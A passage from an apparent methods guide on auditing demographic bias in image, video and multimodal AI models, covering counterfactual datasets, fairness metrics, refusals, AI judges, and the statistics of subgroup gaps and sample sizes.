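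The specificity check removed more than half of the pairs that had passed the other two checks, leaving 11,821 of 26,733. When Ramesh and colleagues put the removed pairs back, the six recognition systems they tested failed to match more pairs for most combinations of feature and group, with large increases for facial hair and for items that cover the face. An auditor using a dataset without this check would have attributed errors to facial hair that were partly caused by something else.

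The checks often make mistakes. Ramesh and colleagues report that up to 84% of the accepted pairs met the requirements if at least one respondent had to agree with the detectors, but 63% did if a majority had to agree. The skin-tone check was right only 46.7% of the time for East Asian women, so results for that combination are unreliable.

The dataset also addresses a narrower question than the one Liang and colleagues asked. Giving someone a darker skin tone tests whether a system still recognises that person, not whether it works equally well for people with darker skin. The dataset allows demographic comparisons because it includes the same edits for every group. For example, when sunglasses were added, Amazon's Rekognition failed to match 24% of pairs for East Asian men and 29% for East Asian women, but no more than 4% for any other group. Each figure is based on about 75 pairs.

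### Repainting the person with a diffusion model

GAN edits work best on close-up faces. To show a whole person at work, dataset makers use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a text prompt. Changing a word in the prompt tends to change the whole picture, so asking for an Asian male doctor instead of a Hispanic female one may also change the consulting room.

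Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023), in *SocialCounterfactuals*, used a technique called Prompt-to-Prompt to keep the layout similar while changing the person. As a diffusion model generates a picture, it calculates maps of which words affect which parts, and Prompt-to-Prompt shares these maps among all the pictures in a set. Sharing them for too many steps can prevent the person from changing enough, and sharing them for too few lets the background change. Howard and colleagues chose the proportion of steps at random, between 10% and 90%, and made 100 versions of every set. They covered 260 occupations and varied two attributes at a time out of race, gender and physical characteristics.

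This produced 5.4 million images, which went through three filters. The first used CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, to remove pictures that didn't resemble their caption or the rest of their set. The second removed unsafe content. The third removed sets in which CLIP couldn't detect the intended attributes. About 3% of the images, or 170,832, remained. In a sample of sets that varied race and gender, 97.5% of the remaining images matched their captions, up from 90.8% before the third filter.

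Howard and colleagues used the images to test six models that match pictures with text. They gave each model a neutral query, such as "a construction worker", and looked at who appeared in the top results. Their measure, MaxSkew, compares the most over-represented group with the share it should have:

MaxSkew = ln(group's share of the results / its desired share)

Six races and two genders make 12 combinations, and the test used the top 12 results, so an even outcome is one result per combination. A combination that takes three of the 12 places scores ln 3, or about 1.10. The average score on a held-back fifth of the occupations was 1.40 for the model ALIP, 1.02 for CLIP and 0.98 for FLAVA.

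Howard and colleagues conclude that all six models are significantly skewed. But drawing 12 pictures at random from a large, evenly mixed pool would also give an average MaxSkew of about 1.0, because some combination nearly always turns up two or three times. Of these three models, only ALIP stands out by that standard. Matched sets justify a stricter standard. A model unaffected by who was in the picture would give all 12 images in a set nearly the same score and tend to return them together, so its MaxSkew would be close to zero. CLIP and FLAVA had values that low for several occupations, which would almost never happen with random selection. The averages therefore suggest that the person shown makes some difference to these two models, but they aren't enough to determine how much of the skew is systematic.

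The models also skewed in different directions. Four models strongly favoured men for the query about doctors. OpenCLIP mostly returned Asian men, and the other three mostly returned Indian men. CLIP returned slightly more women than men but no Black women. With only 12 places, a random draw would leave out any one combination of race and gender about a third of the time, so that absence is weak evidence by itself.

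Lui, Chia and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Diffusion Perturbations for Measuring Fairness in Computer Vision*, kept the background more constant. They generated pictures of chefs, doctors, firefighters, mechanics and pilots, and used a model that answers questions about images to discard those with the wrong occupation or distorted limbs. They then used other software to trace the person's outline, and a diffusion model repainted only the area inside it four times, from prompts for a Black, Caucasian, Asian or Indian person in the same job. They kept a set only if FairFace classified each of the four pictures as the intended race. This produced 24,000 images, 1,200 for each combination of race and occupation.

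A test that is too easy can hide racial differences in a model's accuracy. The models had to choose the right occupation from a list. When the alternatives were easy to rule out, accuracy was between 92% and 99% and the person's race made almost no difference. Lui and colleagues then offered closer alternatives, such as "line cook" for a chef and "physician assistant" for a doctor. With these, accuracy was 6.1 percentage points lower for Black faces than for Caucasian faces, and 3.2 points lower for both East Asian and Indian faces. Two versions of CLIP labelled Black chefs as line cooks about twice as often as Caucasian chefs.

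Some of these labels are hard to tell apart by sight. For example, a white coat and stethoscope fit a physician assistant as well as a doctor. The comparison between races is still valid, because a model that ignored race would make the same mistakes for each. The clothes are a bigger concern because they lie inside the outline, so the diffusion model repainted them too. If it gave Black chefs plainer jackets, the label "line cook" would partly reflect the jacket. In a sample of errors, Lui and colleagues found that most of the misclassified images resembled the correctly classified Caucasian ones, which suggests that the errors came more often from the models being tested than from the pictures.

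The apparent gender also changed in some repainted images. Lui and colleagues made a smaller set with the gender stated in both prompts, and the models ranked in the same order from most to least consistent. This supports their ranking, but it doesn't show that the gaps between races would stay the same size.

Both diffusion datasets used other models to select their images, which affects what they can test. Howard and colleagues filtered their images with CLIP and then audited CLIP, so the set contains only people whose race and gender CLIP could detect. The FairFace filter is similarly more likely to keep faces that look typical of their group. Lui and colleagues tried to rule out an advantage for models that resembled their first filter by repeating the test on scenes that every model had classified correctly before the repainting. The ranking of the models again stayed the same.

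### The same words from a different face

An auditor can avoid many of these problems by giving the model a task in which the person shouldn't matter. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated short lecture excerpts from 1 to 10 for qualities such as clarity and student engagement. Each excerpt appeared as text on top of a picture of a teacher in a classroom. The pictures showed four generated teachers (a Black woman, a White woman, a Black man and a White man) in the same classroom, with similar clothes and poses. Each of the 4,000 excerpts appeared with all four teachers.

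The ratings differed significantly by race or gender in 18 of 32 comparisons. White teachers usually got the higher ratings. Women were rated higher than men for third-grade lessons, while men were rated higher on every quality for graduate-level mathematics. There were no significant differences for graduate-level English literature. All the effects were small, at most about a tenth of a point. A larger problem is that each combination of race and gender had only one picture. Thousands of excerpts give a precise estimate of how these four images affect GPT-4o's ratings, but they can't show whether another picture of a Black woman would have the same effect.

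The lip-sync experiment by Nachesa and colleagues is much stronger in this respect, with 50 faces for each combination of gender and ethnicity. It uses faces as the "guises" in a design based on the matched-guise method from sociolinguistics, in which listeners judge the same speaker in different guises without knowing that it is one person.

Of the two models in the test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash received the full video, while mWhisper-Flamingo received only a greyscale crop around the mouth. Hairstyle and clothing therefore can't explain the differences in mWhisper-Flamingo's transcripts, though facial hair, skin tone and lip-sync errors could.

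In quiet recordings, both models made more errors with video than with sound alone. On Indian-accented speech, Gemini made 10.8 errors per hundred words with video and 7.2 without. A user with a clear recording would do better to leave the video out, so gaps between faces in that condition matter less in practice. Nachesa and colleagues also added background chatter, where a view of the lips ought to help. Video then reduced Gemini's errors on Indian and US accents, but error rates still varied with the face shown, by up to 2.73 errors per hundred words for Gemini and 3.95 for mWhisper-Flamingo.

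Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, used the same approach to test how models judge a speaker. They paired recordings of native English and Korean speakers with videos of people of different apparent races. In English, most of the closed models reported a foreign accent when the person looked Asian, although the audio was the same standard native speech. In Korean, the same models rated speakers as more competent than a baseline whatever their appearance, and the increase was largest for speakers who looked White or Black. So a gap found in one language could shrink or reverse in another, even with perfectly matched videos.

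### Whether race can be swapped

Some critics reject the idea behind all these edits, which is that an editor can change a person's race while the rest of the person stays the same. They see race as a social position rather than a visual feature, one that involves ancestry, family history, where people live and how others have treated them. In their view, changing the pixels in a picture of a White doctor does not show what a Black doctor would be like, and they call the practice "high-tech blackface". They also object on moral grounds that dataset makers can produce as many Black faces as they like without involving any Black people.

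The objection also has a technical side. "The same person, but Black" doesn't specify a picture, so an editor has to decide what changes. If the editor darkens the skin and keeps straight blond hair, a model's output may change because the combination is unusual, which has little to do with how the model treats Black people. If the editor lets a generator change the hair, nose and clothing as well, the measured effect includes all of them, in whatever mixture the generator associates with the word "Black".

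Researchers who use these methods reply that they are testing only perception. Howard and colleagues define every race and gender label in their dataset as perceived and make no claim about identity. Lui and colleagues accept that race is socially constructed and that nobody can identify it from appearance alone, but they point out that much of the harm of racism comes from racial profiling, which relies heavily on appearance. A model given only a photograph has no access to family history. If it labels a chef a line cook when the face changes, it has responded to appearance, and it could mislabel a real chef in the same way.

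This reply works only for the claim that a model's output changes when a picture changes in ways that lead viewers to see a person of another race. It doesn't cover unequal treatment based on an accent, a name or a neighbourhood, or settle which visual features should count as part of race. Lui and colleagues acknowledge that generators may have learned narrow representations of some groups, and that their dataset could reinforce a fixed idea of what people of each race look like. VALID's makers reduced that risk by asking volunteers from each group to correct the avatars, which also partly answers the complaint about leaving people out.

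With rendered avatars, a team can at least measure how much its own choices affect the results. It could render the 60 scenes once with the same short haircut on every avatar of the same gender, and again with hairstyles that volunteers from each group consider natural. A gap between groups that appears only in the second version would suggest that hair is the cause, while a gap in both would have to come from something else about the avatars.

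## Scoring each subgroup and measuring the gap

The team in the invented example marked each answer right or wrong and compared accuracy across subgroups. Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, which is a problem if some mistakes do more harm than others.

Deepfake detectors make two kinds of mistake. A detector gives each video a score from 0 to 1 and flags it as fake if the score reaches a threshold. For each subgroup, an auditor can calculate four scores:

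- Accuracy is the share of all videos that the detector classifies correctly.
- The true positive rate is the share of fake videos that it flags. If this is low for a subgroup, more fakes of those people go unnoticed.
- The false positive rate is the share of real videos that it flags. If this is high, people in the subgroup are more likely to have a genuine recording dismissed as fake.
- AUROC, which many papers shorten to AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real video. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Some papers multiply it by 100.

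Suppose two subgroups each have 100 real and 100 fake videos. A detector misses 20 fakes in group A, flags 20 real videos as fake in group B and makes no other mistakes. Its accuracy is 90% for both groups, so comparing accuracy alone would not show that it makes a different kind of error in each.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of real and fake videos. The test set of *FairTalking-Bench*, the deepfake benchmark by Wu and colleagues, has about eight fakes for every real video, so labeling every video fake would be 88.9% accurate. Before any training on the benchmark, the detector TALL was 88.54% accurate on the test set, but its AUROC was 35.75%, worse than random guessing.

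### Summarising several subgroups

The simplest summary is the gap between the highest and lowest subgroup scores, which is 8.3 points in the invented example. With many small subgroups, this gap tends to be large even if the model works equally well for all of them, because a few will score unusually high or low by chance.

A ratio shows relative harm. The model in the example gets 29 questions wrong for darker-skinned women and 19 for lighter-skinned men, or about 1.5 times as many errors for the women. Ratios matter most when errors are rare. False positive rates of 0.1% and 0.4% differ by only 0.3 percentage points, but people in the second group face false positives four times as often.

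The standard deviation measures the spread of all the scores and is 3.0 points in the example. It can make severe harm to one group look minor. If a model is 90% accurate on 47 subgroups and 50% accurate on one, the gap is 40 points but the standard deviation is only 5.7.

Two other measures compare the detector's decisions across groups. Equalized odds requires the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be the same for every group, so the difference between groups A and B above would violate it. Demographic parity requires the detector to flag the same share of each group's videos, whether or not they are fake. It suits cases where being flagged is itself the harm, but even a perfect detector fails it if one group's videos include a higher share of fakes.

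A model that is equally bad for everyone can look fair on all these measures, so an auditor should also report the lowest subgroup score.

### How AUROC can hide a gap

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores within a subgroup. Suppose a detector gives these scores to four videos from each of two subgroups:

| Subgroup | Real videos | Fake videos | AUROC | Fakes flagged at 0.5 | Real videos flagged at 0.5 |
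|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.45 | 1.0 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| B | 0.55, 0.60 | 0.80, 0.90 | 1.0 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Within each subgroup, every fake scores higher than every real video, so both AUROCs are perfect. But with a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses every fake in A and flags every real video in B. Accuracy is 50% for both, so it doesn't show this difference either.

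No single threshold works for both subgroups. At 0.3 the detector classifies every video in A correctly but flags every video in B as fake, while at 0.7 it classifies every video in B correctly but misses every fake in A. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides which group's videos are misclassified. Calculating AUROC over all eight videos together does reveal the problem, because it falls to 0.75.

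Wu and colleagues found a milder case in the FTCN detector. With a threshold strict enough to flag at most 0.1% of real videos, it caught 42.8% of the fakes of men and 31.2% of the fakes of women. With a 1% limit, the rates were 89.4% and 89.3%. The test set has only 291 real videos, so the 0.1% limit allows no false alarms, and the threshold depends on the highest-scoring real video. Different real videos could have produced a different threshold and perhaps a different gap.

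### Refusals and undetected faces

When a model gives no answer, the auditor has to decide how to count it. Suppose a model answers all 120 questions about group A and gets 90 right, or 75%. For group B, it refuses 30 questions and gets 81 of the other 90 right. If the auditor drops the refusals, B scores 90% and leads by 15 points. If the auditor counts them as wrong, B scores 67.5% and trails by 7.5 points.

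*Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* counts missing answers as wrong. In one of its tests, Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal had to identify a speaker's gender from a short recording. It was right for 58.3% of women and no men, but it gave no usable answer for 40.0% of the women and 32.5% of the men. When it did answer, it almost always answered "female", so it was right for 97% of those women and none of those men. Counting missing answers as wrong therefore reduced the measured gap from 97 percentage points to 58.3.

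Refusal rates can differ by group. *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) tested six vision-language models with questions about generated pictures of people from five groups. Four models refused at most 2.2% of the time. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of questions about Asian people and 49.1% about Middle Eastern people, while Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% about Asian people and 35.4% about Black people. Each group had only ten pictures, so one unusual picture could have had a large effect, but the difference persisted with ten real photographs per group. Phi-3.5-Vision and Qwen2-VL are both small and old by current standards.

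Sending a request once may not be enough to measure a refusal rate. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) sent the same picture and editing request five times. Google's Gemini gave consistent results, but OpenAI's GPT sometimes refused and sometimes complied.

One way to avoid refusals is to ask about something other than the person. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes tasks such as writing a story or explaining a term, with a photograph supplied as information about the user. No model refused any of the sampled prompts, whereas models often refused prompts from earlier bias benchmarks. But these tasks measure a different kind of bias and can't replace a test of whether a model understands what a depicted person is doing.

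Whether a refusal should count as an error depends on the question. A refusal to identify what someone is holding is an error, but a refusal to judge someone's character from their face may be appropriate. Readers can decide how to treat refusals if the audit reports each subgroup's refusal rate and its accuracy, calculated once with refusals counted as errors and once with them excluded.

Undetected faces cause a similar problem in systems that find a face first and then analyse it. Suppose the software finds 98 of 100 faces in group A and 80 of 100 in group B, then classifies 90% of the detected faces correctly in each group. A table that covers only detected faces shows no gap, but accuracy over all faces is 88.2% for A and 72% for B. This problem also affects the audit of pain detection on SynPAIN. The missing faces are unlikely to be a random sample, since faces that are dark or turned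 away are harder to find and to classify.

### When an AI judge can see the person

When a model answers in its own words, auditors often use a second AI model to judge whether each answer is right. If the judge sees the clip, its own bias can affect the score. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly for every subgroup, but the judge wrongly rejects one in twenty correct answers when the person has darker skin. The measured accuracy for darker-skinned people will be 76%, a gap of 4 points that the tested model did not cause.

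There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that research measuring bias in judges of images and text is limited. The closest evidence comes from tests of simpler models that score generated pictures for quality or fit to a description. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these models on three sets of matched images, including those by Liang and colleagues and by Howard and colleagues. Two of the models, HPS and ImageReward, ranked pictures of White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for negative descriptions such as "dishonest". A third, VQAScore, ranked pictures of White people highest for positive descriptions but much lower for negative ones.

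These biases may depend on the kind of picture. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, changed only the lightness of the skin in each picture. A scorer called LAION-Aesthetics strongly favoured darker skin on generated faces. On photographs of 210 real people, it mostly gave lower scores whether the skin was lightened or darkened, with a slight preference for lighter skin. A team that wants to correct for its judge's bias therefore has to measure that bias on its own clips.

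A judge that scores too high doesn't distort the gap if it inflates every subgroup's scores equally. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026), a vision-language model and human raters assessed the same 500 edited portraits. The model rated edits as successful more often than the human raters did, but both sets of ratings showed the same main racial disparity in how much the edits changed people's skin tone.

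*FairJudge* (Al Sahili, Fetanat and colleagues, 2025) tells the judge to cite visible evidence for each decision and to abstain when there isn't enough. The rules are meant for labelling people and checking whether pictures match their prompts. They might reduce guessing if used to mark answers, but each abstention would create another missing score.

For the 480 clips, the safest option is to give the judge the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, but not the clip. Multiple-choice questions don't require a judge. If the judge must see the clip, the team can pair the same written answer with all eight versions of a scene. The correct answer is the same in each version, so any difference in the marks comes from the judge.

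### The gaps in FairTalking-Bench

Along with its 23,712 fakes, *FairTalking-Bench* contains 2,964 real videos from three public collections, for a total of 26,676. Its 48 subgroups combine gender, race and age. Wu and colleagues use four measures of unfairness, all multiplied by 100. Here g is a subgroup, FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates, and max and min are taken over the subgroups:

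- F_FPR = Σ |FPR(g) − FPR(all videos)|, added up over the subgroups
- F_OAE = max accuracy(g) − min accuracy(g)
- F_DP = max share flagged(g) − min share flagged(g)
- F_MEO = the larger of max TPR(g) − min TPR(g) and max FPR(g) − min FPR(g)

F_FPR is a sum, so it grows with the number of subgroups and can exceed 100. F_DP measures demographic parity, but for these detectors it mostly reflects how the share of fakes varies between subgroups in the test set, because a detector with almost no errors flags about as many videos as there are fakes. After balanced training, three of the four detectors had the same F_DP, 5.63.

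Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether demographically balanced training data makes detectors fairer. They trained each detector on two sets of the same size, one balanced and one not, and tested both versions on the same videos. The results for TALL look like a clear improvement:

| Measure | Imbalanced training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 98.97% | 99.92% |
| F_FPR | 49.38% | 27.33% |
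| F_MEO | 22.22% | 11.11% |
| F_OAE | 3.53% | 1.24% |

The reliability of the drop in F_MEO depends on the number of real videos in the test set. The benchmark uses 80% of its videos for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, which leaves 291 real test videos, or about six for each of the 48 subgroups. With six videos, one false positive changes a subgroup's false positive rate by about 17 percentage points.

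The table avoids part of this problem because it compares only the eight combinations of gender and race, with about 36 real videos each. Even so, the 11-point improvement in F_MEO corresponds to about four videos. After balanced training, TALL made about 13 mistakes in the whole test. Each combination has nearly 300 fakes, so 13 missed fakes could not produce an 11-point gap. The gap must come from a few false alarms on real videos.

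The supplement gives 95% bootstrap intervals, which show how much a result varies when researchers repeatedly redraw the test videos at random. For TALL's F_MEO, the interval is 5.00 to 23.53 with balanced training and 15.71 to 33.88 with imbalanced training. The first interval includes the 22.22 measured after imbalanced training. The improvement could still be real, since both versions were tested on the same videos and a direct comparison would be more precise. But the intervals leave out the variation from retraining each detector.

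When Wu and colleagues split the results into all 48 subgroups, TALL's F_MEO was 33.33 under both kinds of training. With balanced training, its F_FPR was slightly higher (164.76 against 162.34), but its accuracy gap was smaller (4.48 points against 17.65). Two other detectors had an F_MEO of 100 under both kinds of training. This can happen if a detector flags every real video in one tiny subgroup and none in another.

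Other comparisons give mixed support. In a smaller experiment with matched training sets, balance reduced both F_FPR and F_MEO for all four detectors. But Xception had a lower F_MEO after training on an imbalanced set of 1,489 videos (8.33) than after training on the balanced set of 4,743 (22.22). Balanced training probably helps, but the test is too small to show that it halves the gap.

These detectors can also separate real videos from fakes by recognising differences between the source collections, without finding any sign of manipulation. The real videos come from video collections, while the fakes started as Flickr portraits of other people. Wu and colleagues checked for this by training Xception with real videos from one collection at a time and testing it with real videos from another. It was at least 97% accurate, but this doesn't rule out the shortcut, because the fakes still came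 from Flickr portraits.

A second test paired each real video with fakes of the same person speaking the same words. Xception's AUROC fell from 99.98% to 46.24% on one set of pairs, and none of the four detectors scored above 58% on any set. Wu and colleagues then recorded 126 new participants and got similar results, with AUROCs from 37.78% to 50.19%.

They suggest that the detectors had learned to use identity. In a more controlled comparison, they kept the real videos and the audio the same and changed only the pictures used to make the fakes. All four detectors scored at least 97.97% with Flickr portraits and close to 50% with pictures of the people in the real videos. The two sets of pictures differed in both the people shown and the style of photograph, so the comparison can't show which difference the detectors relied on. Either way, the subgroup gaps in the main test may largely measure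 how well a detector tells two collections apart for each group. Those gaps are weak evidence of how fairly it would detect fakes of people whose real videos are also in circulation.

### The gaps in BabelFake

*BabelFake* avoids much of this problem because its real and fake videos both come from recordings of the same 496 consenting participants. It reports AUROC separately for women and men, and for White and non-White people. Most gaps are below 4 points. SpeechForensics, the most accurate detector overall, has the largest gap, at 6.4 points between White and non-White people.

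A detector that doesn't work can still have a small gap. Three of the eleven combinations of detector and training data had an overall AUROC below 50, which is worse than guessing, so their gaps aren't evidence of how a useful detector would treat each group.

Training data also affected the gaps. Detectors trained on the DeepSpeak dataset had gaps below 1.6 points, but one of them scored 75.8 for women and 72.2 for men after retraining on the MAVOS-DD dataset. A fairness finding may therefore apply to only one trained version of a detector.

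The number of people limits subgroup comparisons more than the number of videos does. *BabelFake* has almost 400,000 clips, but its test set contains a fifth of the participants, or about 99 people. If their demographic mix matches that of all participants, about 27 are non-White, including nine Black and four Asian people. A single score for all non-White participants could hide a large gap for any one group among them.

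The labels on some fakes may also be wrong. For face swaps, the makers tried to match the two participants by language, sex, age and ethnicity, but dropped ethnicity first when they couldn't find a match. A clip recorded by a non-White participant could therefore show a White participant's face. If such clips keep the label of the person who recorded them, they would tend to make the measured gap too small. Because *BabelFake* compares AUROC, even a gap of zero wouldn't show that one threshold works equally well for both groups.

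### One model, several tasks

A gap also belongs to a particular task. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* tested models that accept text, images, audio and video, using recordings and photographs of real people. These are some of the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Task | Groups compared | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
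| Identify an action in a video | Age | 83.0% | 88.2% | 5.2 |
| Estimate age from an image | Age | 40.0% | 88.3% | 48.3 |
| Estimate age from a voice | Age | 10.0% | 95.0% | 85.0 |
| Identify an action in a video | Skin tone | 80.7% | 85.1% | 4.4 |
| Decide whether two photographs show the same person | Race and gender | 80.1% | 94.5% | 14.4 |

An auditor who tested only action recognition would think that age made little difference to this model. In the two tasks with large gaps, the person's age group is also the answer, so a model that favours one answer will do well on that group and badly on the others. Gemini placed 56% of the voices in the youngest group, which contained only a quarter of the speakers, so its 95% accuracy on that group partly reflects a tendency to choose it.

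That explanation doesn't apply to the photograph comparison, where the correct answer is "same" or "different" for every group. Gemini was least accurate for Asian women and most accurate for Black women and White men. The photographs came from a different collection than the videos, so the task may not fully explain why this gap is larger than the small ones for action recognition.

The evaluation summarises its gaps with standard deviations but doesn't always use the same formula. For two groups, one common formula gives half the difference between the scores and another gives about 0.71 times the difference. The results for gender from images use the first formula on one dataset and the second on another. The voice results are also inconsistent, with a 10-point gender gap appearing as 7.1 for Gemma 3n on one dataset and as 5.0 for Gemini on another. Publishing every subgroup's score, as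 this evaluation does, lets readers find such inconsistencies and calculate the gaps themselves.

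## Telling a gap from chance when clips or avatars are few

The 8.3-point gap in the 480-clip example depends partly on which scenes the team happened to film and which eight avatars it happened to build. The usual tests treat every clip as an independent trial, so they account only for chance in the choice of scenes. The calculation for avatars builds on this simpler one.

A subgroup score estimates the accuracy the model would have over an endless supply of similar clips. Its standard error is the typical distance between the score and that accuracy. For an accuracy p measured on n independent clips, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 3.7 percentage points when p = 0.8 and n = 120.

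Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error next to every score. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Accuracy for darker-skinned women was 75.8%, with an interval from about 68% to 83%, which includes the overall accuracy of 80%.

Suppose the model's true accuracy is 80% for all four subgroups. The highest measured score would still exceed the lowest by 2.06 standard errors on average, or about 7.5 points, compared with the 8.3 points the team measured.

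A chi-square test compares all four results with the counts expected if the subgroups were equal, which are 96 right and 24 wrong answers in each. The actual counts of right answers differ from 96 by 5, 1, 1 and 5, so the test statistic is

χ² = (25 + 1 + 1 + 25)/96 + (25 + 1 + 1 + 25)/24 = 2.71

With the total fixed, only three of the four counts can vary freely, so the test has 3 degrees of freedom. The p-value is about 0.44, meaning that a model that treated the subgroups equally would produce differences at least this large about 44% of the time.

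### Why the measured gap is usually too big

The highest subgroup score minus the lowest can't be negative, so if the true gap is zero, any chance difference makes the measured gap too large. When the true gap is above zero, the measured gap still tends to be too large, though by less, because chance has probably raised the top subgroup's score and lowered the bottom subgroup's.

The bias grows quickly as subgroups get smaller and more numerous. If the team spread its 480 clips over 48 subgroups, ten in each, a model whose true accuracy is 80% on every subgroup would show an average gap of about 51 points.

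Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising subgroup differences, including the highest-minus-lowest gap, the ratio of highest to lowest, and the variance. In simulations of 5,000 people divided evenly into between 5 and 150 groups, all six overstated the true differences, and the error grew with the number of groups. A model could therefore look more biased by language than by age just because the dataset has 40 languages and 15 age bands.

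Their correction works on the variance of the subgroup scores, because the size of the error is known exactly in that case. On average,

observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

so an auditor can subtract the last term. In the 480-clip example, the observed variance is 12.0 squared points (dividing by three, one less than the number of subgroups) and the average squared standard error is 13.3. The result is below zero, which Lum and colleagues round up to zero. The four scores differ slightly less than chance alone would lead one to expect.

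A common way to put an interval around the corrected variance is the bootstrap, which redraws the clips at random. Each redraw adds noise to scores that are already noisy, so Lum and colleagues subtract nearly twice as much from each redrawn variance. In simulations with 100 groups, the 95% intervals from this "double-corrected" version contained the true variance at least 93.0% of the time, compared with at most 15.4% for intervals from the uncorrected variance. On census data used to predict income, the uncorrected intervals indicated that a model's true positive rate differed by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

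The same problem probably affects Wu and colleagues' bootstrap intervals for the deepfake detector TALL, because F_MEO is also a highest-minus-lowest measure. Both intervals extend about twice as far above the measured value as below it, and this bias would shift them upward.

### How many clips to collect

An auditor can work out the smallest detectable gap before making any clips. For two subgroups with true accuracies p₁ and p₂, the number of clips needed in each is

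n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. To tell 80% from 75%, the team would need about 1,090 clips in each subgroup. With 120 in each, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 14 points or more. The gap is squared in the formula, so detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many clips.

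Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, extend this formula to cases where an auditor wants to show that a gap exceeds some tolerated amount, not just zero. The denominator then contains the difference between the expected gap and the tolerance. If the team tolerates a gap of 2 points and expects a gap of 5, the difference is 3 points, and the team needs about 3,000 clips per subgroup.

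Unequal subgroup sizes are sometimes more efficient than equal ones. Scores near 50% vary more from sample to sample than scores near 100%, so Singh and colleagues give more items to the subgroup with the more variable score. If a team expects accuracies of 95% and 75%, it should assign about two thirds of its clips to the subgroup with the 75% accuracy.

Some metrics also use only part of the data. With the mix of real and fake videos in *FairTalking-Bench*, an audit needs about nine videos for every one that counts towards the false positive rate.

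### Testing many subgroups at once

Four subgroups make six pairs. If a team tests each pair separately at the 5% level and the subgroups are truly equal, it has about a 20% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. With 48 subgroups there are 1,128 pairs, and a false alarm is almost certain.

Comparing only the best and worst subgroups can make a chance gap look real, because the team picks them after seeing the scores. An ordinary test of darker-skinned women against lighter-skinned men gives a p-value of about 0.11, much closer to the 5% threshold than the 0.44 from the chi-square test. But that threshold assumes that the team chose the pair in advance.

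The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With six pairs, a difference would need a p-value below about 0.008 to count as significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences the auditor reports, which suits an exploratory audit where the auditor will follow up each one.

A shuffling test can account for the choice of pair. *KAISEN* (2026), an auditing system for models that predict clinical risk, uses one for the largest gap between any two groups. The program shuffles the group labels 5,000 times, finds the largest gap each time, and counts how often that gap is at least as large as the real one. When an audit makes several such comparisons, it also applies the Benjamini-Hochberg method. If the team shuffled the subgroup labels on its 480 clips, about four shuffles in ten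 would give a largest gap of 8.3 points or more.

None of these methods makes up for a lack of data. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) shows that the total sample needed to test the largest gap reliably grows at least in proportion to the number of groups. A team that doubles its subgroups will probably need about twice as many clips in total.

Subgroups in the same audit can also be of very different sizes. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, object to the common practice of flagging any gap above a fixed threshold, such as 10 points, whatever the size of the group. Their method compares each subgroup with everyone else and chooses the test according to the amount of data:

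1. Count the favourable and unfavourable outcomes inside and outside the subgroup.
2. If all four counts are at least 30, use a Wald test, which divides the difference by its standard error and assumes that the result follows a bell curve.
3. If any count is lower, use a Bayesian test. It starts by treating all combinations of rates as equally plausible, updates this with the data, and draws many plausible values of the difference.
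4. Report a violation if the resulting 95% interval excludes zero.

If a right answer counts as the favourable outcome, the Bayesian test only just applies to the 480-clip example, because the model got only 29 questions wrong for darker-skinned women. The model's accuracy is 5.6 points lower for them than for everyone else, with an interval from roughly 15 points below to 3 points above, and the test reports no violation.

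Ferrara and colleagues tried their method on criminal-justice and census data, splitting each dataset at random 20 times. For one small group, a fixed 10-point threshold flagged unfairness in about half of the splits, while their test consistently found too little evidence. For one very large group, their test detected a small difference that the threshold missed.

They also calculate how small a group can be before the test becomes useless. If a model gives 30% of all people an unfavourable decision, a group of ten needs at least six such decisions to count as disadvantaged. If the overall rate is 90%, a group needs at least 35 members to count as disadvantaged, even if all of them get an unfavourable decision. These minimums assume independent observations, so they are too low for clips that share an avatar.

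### Why a non-significant gap doesn't show equality

A p-value of 0.44 means that the data are compatible with equal treatment, but they are also compatible with a large gap. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy between lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women runs from −2 to +18 points, so the team can't rule out that the model is 18 points less accurate for darker-skinned women.

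Some auditing methods nevertheless treat a failure to find a difference as a pass. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) certifies a model as fair if the confidence intervals for its disparities contain zero, so an auditor can make certification more likely by collecting less data. *KAISEN* avoids this mistake by marking small groups as untested and stating the smallest effect each comparison could detect.

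To support a claim of equality, the team needs an equivalence test. Before looking at any scores, the team sets a margin, the largest difference it would treat as unimportant. It then assumes the subgroups differ by at least that much, and rejects that assumption only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

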